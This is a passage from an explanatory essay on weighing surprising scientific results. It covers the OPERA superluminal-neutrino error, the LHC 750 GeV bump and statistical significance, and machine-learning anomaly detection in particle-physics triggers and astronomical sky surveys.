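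This didn't quite settle the matter, because OPERA's neutrinos had about 1,700 times as much energy as those from the supernova, and the extra speed might have increased with energy. But if it grew as a fixed power of the energy, it would have had to grow very steeply to stay within the supernova limit. In a sample OPERA examined, the more energetic half would then have gained about four times as many nanoseconds as the other half. In a November 2011 revision of the paper, the gains were 68 and 55 ns respectively, each with an uncertainty of almost 20 ns. That disagrees with a fourfold difference by about two standard deviations, which is some evidence against this explanation, but not strong evidence.

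A more damaging objection appeared about a week after the announcement. A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off light and slows down. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, argued that a neutrino moving faster than light in empty space would lose energy in a similar way, by throwing off pairs of electrons and positrons. Each pair would take about three-quarters of its energy. The rate of loss rises with the sixth power of the energy E:

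dE/dx = −K E⁶

Here x is the distance travelled, and K depends on the neutrino's extra speed and the strength of the weak nuclear force. Adding up the loss over the whole journey gives

1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/E_T⁵

where E₀ is the energy at the start and E_T, for OPERA's speed and distance, is about 12.5 GeV (billion electron volts). A neutrino that set out with 10 GeV would arrive with about 9.4, but one that set out with 40 would arrive with only 12.5. Almost nothing above that should have reached Italy. OPERA's beam averaged 17 GeV, and the more energetic half of that sample averaged 41.

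ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, looked for the electron pairs and found none. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that this result limited any extra speed to about a thousandth of what OPERA had claimed.

Theorists did find exceptions. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) describes a kind of model to which the energy-loss argument does not apply. Evslin (2011), in *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models*, discusses models in which neutrinos and electrons can both exceed the usual limit, but only inside dense matter. Such a model could also fit the supernova observations, because those neutrinos had mostly crossed empty space. But like Weber's suggestion about stored energy, each exception added a special condition to the claim, which made it less likely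 to be true even before the evidence was weighed.

### Six standard deviations against a strong prior

The calculation from the worked example near the start applies here, but with three explanations to compare. The figures are again invented. Suppose that before the experiment, a physicist saw a one-in-a-million chance that neutrinos travel faster than light by about the amount OPERA found. The timing chain had roughly ten links. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of an unnoticed fault, the chance of at least one fault would be about 1 in 50. Suppose also that 1 in 20 such faults would make neutrinos look about 60 ns early.

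| Explanation | Chance beforehand | Chance it would give about 60 ns | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos are faster than light | 1 in a million | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Unknown fault in the equipment | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | about 99.9% |
| Chance alone | nearly 1 | 1 in a billion | about 0.0001% |

The last column is the product of the two chances in each row, divided by the total of those products for all three rows. The six standard deviations are used only in the bottom row. They make chance an extremely implausible explanation, but they don't help distinguish a fast neutrino from a slow clock. If OPERA had recorded a hundred times as many neutrinos, the bottom row would have shrunk to almost zero and the other two would have stayed the same.

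The systematic uncertainty of 7.4 ns doesn't make faster-than-light neutrinos more likely either, since it covers only errors that the team knew about and had estimated correctly. Taken at face value, the MINOS result fits OPERA's speed about three times better than it fits the speed of light, which would raise the probability that the neutrinos were faster than light from 0.1% to 0.3%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability of one in a million. A physicist who started at one in a thousand would end up thinking the claim about as likely as a fault. Any exact figure is hard to defend, but the supernova and the energy-loss argument are both reasons to choose a lower one. So is the track record that the theorist Giovanni Amelino-Camelia mentioned to Physics World: experimental results have often seemed to promise a revolution in physics, but later work has confirmed only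 a small fraction of them.

### The loose fibre and the fast clock

OPERA's physicists first tested their statistical method. If the neutrinos' departure times didn't follow the shape of the proton burst, for instance because the target heated up during it, the fit would be wrong. In October and November 2011, CERN sent protons in pulses about 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so the team could match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, and only 20 neutrinos passed the selection. They arrived 62.1 ns early on average, with a statistical uncertainty of 3.7 ns.

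This ruled out the long bursts as the cause. But the test used the same clocks and cables as the first, so it was not an independent confirmation, though people who read only the headlines may have taken it for one. In the calculation above, a timing fault would be as likely as a real effect to produce this result, so the 0.1% should hardly have changed.

In December, the team measured the delay in the optical fibre again and found it 73 ns longer than in 2006. They traced the difference to a fibre connector that was not screwed in properly. Less light got through, so the electrical pulse at the far end took longer to reach the level that triggered the master clock. The clock therefore ran 73 ns behind and recorded every neutrino's arrival 73 ns too early. When the team fixed the connection, the delay returned to its old value.

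They also found an error in the opposite direction. The master clock synchronised every 0.6 seconds and in between relied on its own oscillator, which ran fast by 124 ns per second. It would therefore record the right time for a neutrino that arrived at the beginning of a cycle, but a time about 74 ns too late for one that arrived at the end. Commissariat (2012), in *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?*, suggests that without this second fault the total error would have been larger, and perhaps implausible enough to make the researchers suspicious. That seems doubtful, since arriving 73 ns early is hardly less plausible than arriving 60 ns early.

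OPERA disclosed both problems in February 2012, before it knew how much of the result they explained. In March, ICARUS published its own timing of the short pulses. It had detected only seven neutrinos, but its total uncertainty of about 10 ns was small enough to rule out that they had arrived 60 ns early. ICARUS had used the same distance survey and GPS link between the laboratories as OPERA, but had its own underground electronics, so its result pointed to a fault in OPERA's part of the timing chain.

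| Measurement | Neutrinos | Early arrival, with statistical and systematic uncertainty (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA, September 2011 | about 16,000 | 60.7 ± 6.9 ± 7.4 |
| OPERA, revised in November 2011 | 15,223 | 57.8 ± 7.8, +8.3/−5.9 |
| ICARUS, short pulses of 2011 | 7 | 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 |
| ICARUS, short pulses of May 2012 | 25 | 0.1 ± 0.7 ± 2.4 |
| OPERA, corrected in July 2012 | 15,223 | 6.5 ± 7.4, +8.3/−8.0 |

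The corrected figure comes from the same 15,223 neutrinos as the November one. Its statistical uncertainty barely changed, but the measured arrival time moved by 51 ns. For the 20 neutrinos from the short pulses, it moved by 64 ns, to 1.9 ns later than light. In May 2012, four experiments at Gran Sasso timed a new run of short pulses. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues, 2012) reports ICARUS's result and notes that the other experiments agreed.

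Ohm, at Bell Labs, had left a source of noise off his list. OPERA's list did include the fibre, with an uncertainty of 1 ns. That figure was right when the team measured it but became wrong later.

A separate study showed when OPERA's timing had been off. It used muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the air. A few very energetic muons cross the laboratory horizontally, through a place where the mountain is unusually thin, and some pass through OPERA and then through LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) compared the times that the two detectors had recorded for 306 of these muons since 2007. From August 2008 to December 2011, the gap between the times was 73 ± 9 ns longer than before and after that period. The comparison did not depend on CERN's beam or the distance to Geneva, so it was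 an independent check on OPERA's clock.

OPERA's speed measurement used only neutrinos from 2009 to 2011, all within the faulty period, so splitting them by date could not have exposed the error. By the end of 2010, the two detectors had already recorded 190 of the muons, enough to show the shift clearly. But the teams had originally planned to compare their records to study large showers of cosmic rays, and the idea of using the muons to check a clock came later.

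### Whether to publish

OPERA's members had disagreed about whether to announce the result. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that several of the 30 group leaders wanted more checks first, and that the argument grew so heated that the collaboration held a vote. A majority backed the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, who proposed posting the paper online and giving seminars before sending it to a journal. About ten senior members refused to sign the paper.

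Ereditato argued that the team had done everything it could and that outsiders might see what it had missed. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign the paper, answered, "There are so many things that people outside can't check." One of those things was a loose connector under a mountain. Outsiders gave strong reasons to suspect a fault, but OPERA's own physicists found it by repeating an old measurement.

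The dissenters deserve only limited credit, however. One check they wanted was a separate statistical analysis, and the short pulses later showed that the statistics were fine. Another was to time the neutrinos with a different part of the detector, but that part used the same master clock and so would have shown the same early arrival. This check would have exposed the fault only if measuring the cables for it had led somebody to recheck the fibre.

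OPERA's announcement did lead CERN to provide the short pulses, and ICARUS and the other experiments to begin timing neutrinos. These tests would have mattered a great deal if the effect had been real. But a fault was much more likely, so it would have been better to measure every delay again before the announcement. Reich reports in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* that the physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the team had not made these checks first. The fibre was not the obvious place to start at the time, but there were only about ten links, and the team could have checked them all.

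The way the team announced the result caused as much trouble as the decision to announce it. The paper was careful. It said the team was still looking for unknown errors, and it offered no theory, much as Penzias and Wilson had kept cosmology out of their letter. Luca Stanco, another group leader who had not signed, complained that Ereditato had been less careful with the press. According to Stanco in Commissariat's *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*, 55% voted no confidence in Ereditato in March 2012, short of the 67% needed to remove him. Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned anyway. Ereditato still maintained that it had been right to publish an "uncomfortable" result and let others examine it.

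### Defying the data

Physicists who rejected the result in the autumn of 2011 could not say what was wrong with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, had defended this position in a 2007 blog post, *I Defy the Data!* Someone who defies the data says openly that an experiment contradicts a theory, that they are keeping the theory, and that the experiment must be wrong somehow. They don't have to explain the error or suggest that the experimenters were careless or dishonest.

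Unlike Polanyi, who explained away odd results in his own laboratory, Yudkowsky wants scientists to make the contradiction public. He thinks a result worth defying should get priority for replication, and that the scientist who defies it should accept in advance that a successful replication would count against the theory. One commenter on his post thought OPERA's physicists had all but defied their own data in the last paragraph of their paper.

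Yudkowsky says a scientist can defy one experiment, but after several must either give up the theory or find a specific reason to dismiss the data. The invented figures above lead to a similar limit. Suppose a second experiment, with entirely separate timing, had also found neutrinos about 60 ns early, and that the chance of a fault causing this was again 1 in 1,000. The claim would then have been about as likely as not, and a third such experiment would have made it about 99.9% certain. This reasoning requires experiments that can go wrong independently. OPERA's short-pulse run could be counted as a second experiment, but it was not independent of the first in this way, so physicists were right to go on defying both.

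The theory also has to be good enough to justify defying the result. Relativity had passed a century of tests, including one on neutrinos. The models that predicted slow ozone loss had no comparable record over Antarctica, and a scientist who used them to defy the readings from Halley Bay would have been wrong.

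## Bumps in collider data, and software that looks for unusual events

In December 2015, physicists at CERN reported signs of a new particle. The signal had only modest statistical significance, far less than OPERA's fast neutrinos, but it was much easier to believe because it had plenty of plausible explanations. By August 2016 the signal had disappeared, although apparently no one had made a mistake.

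The evidence came from ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), where beams of protons collide. When a collision produces two photons, or particles of light, physicists can calculate the mass of a particle that would have decayed into them:

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the photons' energies and θ is the angle between their paths. Unrelated photons give a smooth spread of masses, but pairs from one kind of particle give masses close to that particle's own, which make a bump on the graph. The Higgs boson first showed up this way in 2011.

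*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) described a bump near 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs. In one of its two searches, ATLAS expected known processes to produce only about 7 photon pairs between 720 and 780 GeV, so a small number of extra pairs could make a bump.

### Local and global significance

Physicists call a standard deviation a sigma (σ). The ATLAS bump had a local significance of 3.9σ, which means that if there were no new particle, an excess that large at that mass and width would turn up about once in 21,000 experiments. (The width is the natural spread in the mass of a short-lived particle.)

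But nobody had predicted a particle at 750 GeV. ATLAS had searched from 200 to 2,000 GeV, for widths of up to 10% of the mass, and would have been just as interested in a bump anywhere else in that range. The more places physicists look, the more likely they are to find a large fluctuation in one of them, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. To allow for it, ATLAS simulated many data sets that contained no new particle, searched each one in the same way, and noted the most significant bump. About 1 in 56 had a bump at least as significant as the one in the real data, which corresponds to a global significance of 2.1σ.

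The ratio of the two probabilities is the factor by which the wide search raised the chance of a false alarm:

0.018 / 0.000048 ≈ 370

ATLAS rounded both significances, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 270 to 520. It is roughly as if ATLAS had 370 separate chances to find a bump, although the real searches overlapped because neighbouring masses share many of the same photon pairs.

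CMS had a weaker excess at about 760 GeV. *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), one of the first theory papers about the bump, gives the CMS excess a local significance of up to 2.9σ and a global significance below 1σ. Adding CMS data from lower-energy collisions in 2012 raised these to 3.4σ and 1.6σ.

Even the global figures cover only the search for photon pairs. One reader of *After the hangover* (2016), a post on the physics blog Résonaances, pointed out that the experiments had published more than 1,000 other graphs. If each of 1,000 graphs had a 1 in 56 chance of containing a bump like ATLAS's, chance would produce about 18 of them. The mathematician and blogger Peter Woit guessed in March 2016 that the bump would disappear, and was surprised only that there weren't more like it. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) concludes that a truly global significance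 is hard or impossible to calculate properly.

### Why theorists wrote 500 papers

*And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) reports that theorists wrote roughly 500 papers on what the particle might be. CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016) gives the number as more than 400.

*After the hangover* defends them on the grounds that photon pairs are among the simplest things to measure at the LHC, the particle was easy to fit into existing theories, and the ATLAS and CMS data together gave a local significance of 4.4σ. It uses local significances because global ones are hard to combine across experiments. They are indeed hard to combine, but a local significance doesn't correct for the look-elsewhere effect.

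The agreement between the detectors was a better argument. ATLAS's bump showed roughly where to look in CMS's data, and an excess of 2.9σ at a place chosen beforehand happens by chance only about once in 540 times. However, ATLAS's data favoured a wide bump and CMS's a narrow one. ATLAS's 2012 data also showed a smaller excess than a real particle should have produced, by 1.2σ to 3.3σ depending on the kind of particle.

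Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CMS, told Commissariat that "theorists should have known better". The LHC was going to collect enough data for a decisive check within months anyway, so the experimenters hardly had to decide whether the bump was worth pursuing. Theorists did have to decide, and most of them could have waited without much harm to science, though waiting would have hurt their chances of being first. Another reader of the blog gave a counterexample. Theorists had also written more than 500 papers about a shortage of neutrinos from the Sun, when the evidence was weaker than for the bump, and some of them identified an explanation that an experiment with nuclear reactors later confirmed.

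### What the 2016 data showed

Each detector collected nearly four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015. Luboš Motl, commenting on the blog post, explained that if the bump came from a real particle, the number of extra photon pairs would grow in proportion to the data, while random variation in the background would grow only as the square root. With N times as much data, the significance would therefore rise by a factor of √N. If the bump was a fluctuation, there would be no further extra pairs on average, and the significance would fall by the same factor.

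ATLAS and CMS announced their results in Chicago on 5 August 2016 (*Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data*, Physics Today, 2016). ATLAS had first reprocessed its 2015 data with slightly improved software, which reduced the excess to 3.4σ (Lenzi, *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, 2016). ATLAS now had 4.8 times as much data in total. The CMS figures come from *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2016). The table applies Motl's rule to both experiments, using local significances.

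| | 2015 data | Expected with 2016 data added, if real | Expected if a fluctuation | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 3.4σ | about 7.5σ | about 1.6σ | 2.3σ |
| CMS | 2.9σ | about 6.4σ | about 1.3σ | 0.8σ |

In January 2016, Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues offered another possible explanation in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*. They argued that the curve ATLAS used to describe the background fitted badly at high masses. With a more flexible curve, the local significance fell from 3.9σ to 2σ. However, ATLAS also estimated the background by simulation and got 6.7 pairs, compared with 6.8 from its curve.

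The 2016 data are further evidence against a bad curve. If the curve had been too low near 750 GeV, it should have produced a bump in 2016 as well, since ATLAS used the same formula again. The bump didn't recur, so it was almost certainly noise rather than an artefact of the curve. Repeating the measurement with the same equipment was the right test here, although it couldn't have exposed OPERA's loose fibre.

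### The five-sigma convention

Neither experiment had claimed a discovery. Particle physicists conventionally claim one only at five sigma, an excess that chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries.

*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) traces the 5σ convention to the 1960s, when physicists were finding new particles as bumps on large numbers of graphs. Many of the bumps later went away. According to *New discovery?*, an article in the particle physics magazine *Symmetry*, physicists at Berkeley pinned up their graphs beside computer-generated fakes that assumed there were no new particles. They asked visitors to pick out the real graphs, and nobody could. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld advised theorists to "wait for nearly 5σ effects", and told experimenters that a smaller bump called only for a repeat of the experiment.

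The high threshold was therefore a rough allowance for the look-elsewhere effect, with some protection against unnoticed faults. Robert Cousins, a member of CMS, complains that physicists sometimes apply it after they have corrected for that effect. With ATLAS's factor of 370, the correction would reduce a local significance of 5σ to a global significance of about 3.7σ.

Cousins calls the universal five-sigma rule a myth. He thinks the threshold should depend on how strongly physicists already believed the existing theory, as with OPERA's neutrinos, and on how much harm a mistake would do. He told Symmetry that physicists waited for overwhelming evidence of the Higgs because an error could have weakened confidence in the whole LHC programme.

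The harm an error does also depends on what people do with the result. Announcing a particle that doesn't exist does a lot of damage, while checking more data that the LHC will produce anyway takes little extra effort. The 750 GeV bump justified checking more data but was far too weak to justify announcing a particle, and the experimental teams treated it that way.

There is also a mathematical reason why five sigma can't always mean the same thing. Suppose the accepted theory says some quantity is zero, while a rival allows it to take values over a range of size τ. A measurement with uncertainty s then finds a value z standard deviations from zero. The odds in favour of the accepted theory change by a factor of about

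(τ/s) × e^(−z²/2)

At three sigma, the exponential is 0.011. If τ is 10 times s, the odds on the accepted theory fall to about a ninth of what they were. But if τ is 1,000 times s, the odds rise elevenfold, so the deviation supports the theory it seems to contradict. This happens because the rival allowed so many larger values that it made this small one improbable too. Statisticians call this conflict between significance and odds the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. At five sigma, with τ still 1,000 times s, the odds on the accepted theory fall by a factor of about 270.

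### Choosing which collisions to keep

ATLAS and CMS can look for bumps only in the data they record, which cover a tiny fraction of the collisions. Bunches of protons cross inside each detector 40 million times a second, and physicists call the result of each crossing an event. The first filter in CMS, the Level-1 trigger, runs on programmable chips. It accepts or rejects each event within 3.8 microseconds and keeps about 100,000 a second, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). In 2016, a second filter cut this to under 1,000 a second, so CMS stored fewer than 1 event in 40,000.

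Physicists traditionally program the trigger to keep events with features they expect to be interesting, such as two energetic photons, and it permanently discards the rest. If a new particle produced none of those features, the collider could make it every day without anyone finding out.

CMS has therefore added two programs, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to the Level-1 trigger to select unusual events. Both use a neural network called an autoencoder.

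### How an autoencoder scores an event

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses the measurements of an event into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the measurements from those numbers. A few numbers can't hold everything, so during training the network comes to rely on patterns that most of the training events share. It then rebuilds ordinary events well and unusual ones badly. If xᵢ are the original measurements and xᵢ′ the rebuilt ones, the anomaly score is

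score = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

For example, an autoencoder could have only two inputs, the momenta of two jets (sprays of particles). In ordinary events the jets recoil from each other with nearly equal momentum, so the network can store just the average momentum and use it to rebuild both values.

| Event | Jet momenta | Rebuilt momenta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50, 52 | 51, 51 | 2 |
| Lopsided | 50, 10 | 30, 30 | 800 |
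| Ordinary, high momentum | 500, 520 | 510, 510 | 200 |
| Lopsided, low momentum | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 8 |

The lopsided event in the second row stands out, perhaps because an unknown, invisible particle carried off the missing momentum. A neutrino from a well-understood process could also have carried it off, or part of the detector may have been dead. The score is 800 in each case because it measures how poorly the event fits the patterns in the training data. Nobody can tell from the score whether the cause is new physics, a rare but known process or a fault.

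The last two rows show another weakness. The ordinary event with high momentum scores far above the lopsided one with low momentum because its numbers are bigger. *DECADE* (2025) reports that existing anomaly triggers favour high-momentum events, and proposes adjusting the cut-off so that each event is compared with others of similar momentum.

The real programs use more information. AXOL1TL uses the momentum and direction of up to 10 jets, 4 muons and 4 electrons or photons, and the momentum that seems to be missing. *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* (2023) reports that AXOL1TL needed only 50 billionths of a second per event and less than 1% of the chip's resources. CICADA works at an earlier stage and uses the pattern of energy in the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures particles' energy. Its developers train a large autoencoder and then train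 a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's scores, so that only the smaller network has to run in the trigger.

CMS trains both programs on unlabelled events that it records at random. The training data may include a few examples of new physics, but these would be too rare to affect what the programs learn. The data may also include common detector faults, which the programs would then treat as ordinary.

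Physicists set the cut-off according to how many events they can keep. *Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) tested AXOL1TL at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 events a second. At 1,000 a second, it selects the most unusual 1 in 40,000 events, whether or not any of them contains anything new. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that, in simulations at that rate, adding AXOL1TL improved the trigger's efficiency at catching one hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson, into four bottom quarks, by 46%.

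### Four billion unusual events

AXOL1TL and CICADA ran throughout the collisions of 2024 and selected more than four billion events for permanent storage. Events that no other part of the trigger selected took up less than 1% of the Level-1 trigger's output, according to Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. CMS would otherwise have lost those events permanently.

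Looking at these events one per second, without stopping, would take about 127 years, so physicists have to study them statistically. When CMS plotted the masses of pairs of muons in the events AXOL1TL had selected, familiar particles such as the J/ψ and the Z boson stood out. The Z, which is rarer and more energetic, stood out more than the J/ψ. Vami takes this as a sign that the program picks events physicists would find interesting. The result shows that AXOL1TL isn't just collecting faults, but physicists have known about these particles for decades. CMS has not yet searched the collection for something new.

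In 2025 CMS introduced a fifth version of AXOL1TL. Earlier versions ran only the encoder in the trigger and calculated the score from its output. The fifth version uses the rebuilding error as the score, as in the formula above, and adds another network that first extracts useful features. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that it catches more of most simulated signals than the fourth version at the same total rate. It also beats a conventional trigger based on the total momentum of the jets, while keeping fewer events. CMS is working on a sixth version.

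ATLAS now has its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, which applies one network at Level 1 and another to the events that pass. So far ATLAS is running it very cautiously, with the first stage selecting one event a second and the second stage one every ten seconds. The targets are 500 and 10 a second. ATLAS trained it on 2024 data taken under conditions close to those of 2025. Similar conditions matter because a change in the detector can make ordinary events look strange.

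### Tests with hidden signals

Simulated signals are a limited test when the people who tune a program know what they are looking for. For the LHC Olympics 2020, organisers prepared three "black boxes" of a million simulated events each, and challenged other physicists to find out whether they contained a new particle. More than a hundred researchers took part, and over a dozen teams submitted results. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2021), in *The LHC Olympics 2020*, reveal what was inside:

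- Box 1 contained 834 events from a particle of 3,823 GeV that decayed into two lighter new particles. The organisers chose the number so that a simple count of events would show nothing significant. Random variation in a million events is about 1,000.
- Box 2 contained no new particle.
- Box 3 contained a particle of 4,200 GeV that decayed in two different ways, 1,200 times in one and 2,000 times in the other. A team that found only one kind of decay would not have had a significant result.

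Unlike LIGO's Big Dog exercise, this test could also catch teams that saw signals where there were none. The organisers had also made the background events in each box slightly different from those in the practice data, much as real collisions differ from simulated ones. One altered setting accidentally created a bump in the background of Box 1, and a team flagged it as an anomaly. The data did depart from what the team had reason to expect, but the bump was an artefact of the simulation.

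Kasieczka and colleagues also distinguish particle physics from most other uses of anomaly detection. A bank may be able to identify a single fraudulent payment, but a single collision often contains no useful information, and a new particle becomes apparent only when more similar events turn up than expected. For example, ATLAS found no significant difference between the photon pairs in the 750 GeV bump and those on either side. A program that scored events one at a time would have been unlikely to pick out the pairs in the bump, and if it had, the scores alone couldn't have shown whether there were too many. *Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection in Particle Physics* notes that an autoencoder doesn't estimate the background, so physicists have to get an estimate some other way.

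CMS combined the two approaches in a search of data recorded from 2016 to 2018. It used five methods to score pairs of jets, kept the most unusual 1% of events for each method, and then looked for a bump in the masses of the pairs. One method used an autoencoder. Others trained a network to distinguish events in a narrow range of masses from events that represented the background. If the range contains no new particle, the two groups should look alike, and the network has no real difference to learn.

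In simulations, all five methods were more sensitive than a plain search for bumps but less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal. In the best case, CMS could have discovered a particle 6.4 times rarer than the rarest a plain search could discover. In the real data, the largest excess was at 2,300 GeV, with a local significance of 2.9σ. CMS's 750 GeV bump had the same local significance, but this search had more chances of finding a fluke because it used five methods as well as covering many masses.

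CMS also tested the approach on top quarks, which it knew were in its real data. A network of the second type picked them out without labels at more than ten sigma. Physicists then scrambled the network's inputs one at a time to see which affected the score most. They compared the selected events with the rest on those inputs and found that the unusual jets had a mass of about 173 GeV, contained a bottom quark and split into three parts, as jets from top quarks should.

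Vami argues that physicists could characterise a real discovery in the same way. They could describe one, but they recognised the top quark because they already knew its properties. With an unfamiliar bump, they would still have to rule out a fault in the detector or a mistake in the background estimate. AXOL1TL and CICADA can't learn to do this from their training data, which contain no human verdicts like those astronomers have used to train sky-survey software.

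## Sky surveys: software trained on astronomers' labels

CMS trains its anomaly triggers on events that nobody has looked at, but in astronomy people have inspected many thousands of detections from sky surveys and labelled each one, usually as "real" or "bogus". A bogus detection is an artefact or noise that comes from the camera, the image processing or something like a passing satellite. In 2007 a supernova search first used such labels to train software to make the same decision, and surveys have done so since.

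### What subtraction leaves behind

A survey telescope photographs the same patches of sky over and over. To find what has changed, software subtracts an older reference image of a patch from a new one. Anything that stayed the same should cancel out, leaving a dot wherever a star has exploded or brightened or an asteroid has moved into view.

The images never cancel perfectly. The air blurs stars more on some nights than others, so the software has to align the two images and match their blur. If it aligns a star badly, the subtraction leaves a bright patch beside a dark one. Particles of radiation strike the detector and leave streaks, and very bright stars produce spikes and stray reflections.

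Noise adds more false detections. Surveys usually report anything that stands out by five sigma. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey at Palomar Observatory in California, has a camera with 576 million pixels, so even ideal Gaussian noise would push about 165 pixels over that threshold in every exposure. ZTF can take about 80 exposures an hour. On a typical night it detects between 100,000 and a million events, far too many for people to check.

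### How braai learned to sort them

ZTF's classifier, braai, learned from examples. Explicit rules for rejecting radiation hits or ghosts are hard to write because nobody has a proper statistical model of them, according to *Real-bogus classification for the Zwicky Transient Facility using deep learning* (Duev, Mahabal and colleagues, 2019).

For each detection, braai receives three small cut-out images, 63 pixels square: the new image, the reference and the difference between them. It is a convolutional neural network, which means that it slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the images to pick out simple patterns, and then combines those into larger ones. It ends with a score p between 0 (bogus) and 1 (real). During training, the software compares p with the label y, which is 1 for real and 0 for bogus, and calculates a penalty:

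penalty = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

If the label is "real", a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3. The software repeatedly adjusts the filters to lower the average penalty, so nobody has to specify what a radiation hit looks like.

The team collected 32,640 labelled examples, about 55% of them real. They trained braai on 81% of these, used 9% to decide when to stop training, and kept 10% for testing. With a cut-off score of 0.5, braai missed 1.1% of the real detections in the test set and accepted 2.9% of the bogus ones. With a cut-off of 0.65, both figures were 1.7%. On 2,633 alerts from objects that astronomers had already judged real, braai missed 0.7%. ZTF's previous classifier, which used measurements taken from the images rather than the images themselves, missed 10.7%.

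The share of accepted detections that are real depends on the base rate as well as on these error rates. Suppose a night produces 200,000 detections and 10% are real, a figure invented for illustration. With the 0.5 cut-off, braai would accept 19,780 real detections and 5,220 bogus ones, so about a fifth of what it accepted would be bogus. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 would remove 2,160 of the bogus detections but lose another 120 real ones.

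An astronomer hunting for very young supernovae might not accept that loss, while one with little telescope time might. ZTF therefore sends out alerts regardless of their braai score, and each group chooses its own cut-off. Astronomers can return later to alerts they first ignored, as scientists could with the low ozone readings NASA flagged.

### Rubin's alerts in 2026

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile produces alerts on a larger scale. It issued its first 800,000 in February 2026 and expects to reach seven million a night (Rubin Observatory, 2026). In early May the alerts still covered only a few fields, according to *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates with Vera C. Rubin Observatory Early Alerts* (2026). The observatory's ten-year survey began on 30 June (UW News, *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky*, 2026).

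Rubin's software subtracts a reference image from each new one and, within minutes of the observation, sends an alert for every source it detects in the difference. It marks known solar system objects. The alerts go to seven brokers, systems that add information, sort the alerts and pass them on to astronomers. One broker, ALeRCE, has sorted ZTF's alerts into supernovae, active galaxies, variable stars, asteroids and bogus detections.

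Rubin also gives each detection a reliability score between 0 and 1. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) describes the network that produced these scores for an early release of data. Its developers first trained it on 89,066 sources labeled real, which were simulated or artificially added to images, and an equal number labeled bogus. As with LIGO's blind injections, the developers knew which signals they had planted, so nobody had to judge them by eye. However, the network may do worse on real objects that look different from the planted ones.

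*The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (2025) reports that classifiers have separated real detections from bogus ones with more than 99% accuracy, and suggests that this could be called a solved problem, though astronomers still want improvements. At seven million alerts a night, a 1% error rate would still mean 70,000 mistakes.

Astronomers must also remove real detections that they don't need. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) searched for asteroids in Rubin alerts from eleven nights in July and October. After cuts on the reliability score and other quality measures, about a quarter of the detections Rubin hadn't matched to a known object came from sources it had seen more than twice in the same place. Asteroids move, so they rarely appear that often in one place. Of 6,793 such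 detections near a catalogued asteroid's position, only four came from a repeating source. The search could therefore discard repeating sources without first identifying them.

### Why the strangest objects were mostly artefacts

A classifier like braai can reject bogus detections, but it doesn't identify which of the real ones are unusual. Astronomers look for those with outlier-detection software. SNAD, an international team that specialises in such searches, used this approach on ZTF's records of how more than 2.25 million objects changed in brightness over time. *Anomaly detection in the Zwicky Transient Facility DR3* (Malanchev, Pruzhinskaya and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team reduced each record, or light curve, to 42 numbers, such as how much and how regularly the brightness varied.

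They then ran up to four outlier-finding programs on each of three fields of sky. One was an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks one of the 42 numbers at random and splits the objects at a random value, until each object is alone. An object unlike the rest is usually alone after a few splits. The program repeats this with many random sets of splits, called trees, and gives the highest scores to the objects that take the fewest splits on average.

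An expert examined the top 40 objects from each program, 277 in all after removing duplicates.

| Field | Outliers | Bogus | Known objects | Uncatalogued objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda galaxy | 101 | 80 | 14 | 7 |
| Far from the Milky Way's plane | 113 | 95 | 10 | 8 |
| In the Milky Way's plane | 63 | 13 | 42 | 8 |
| All three | 277 | 188 (68%) | 66 (24%) | 23 (8%) |

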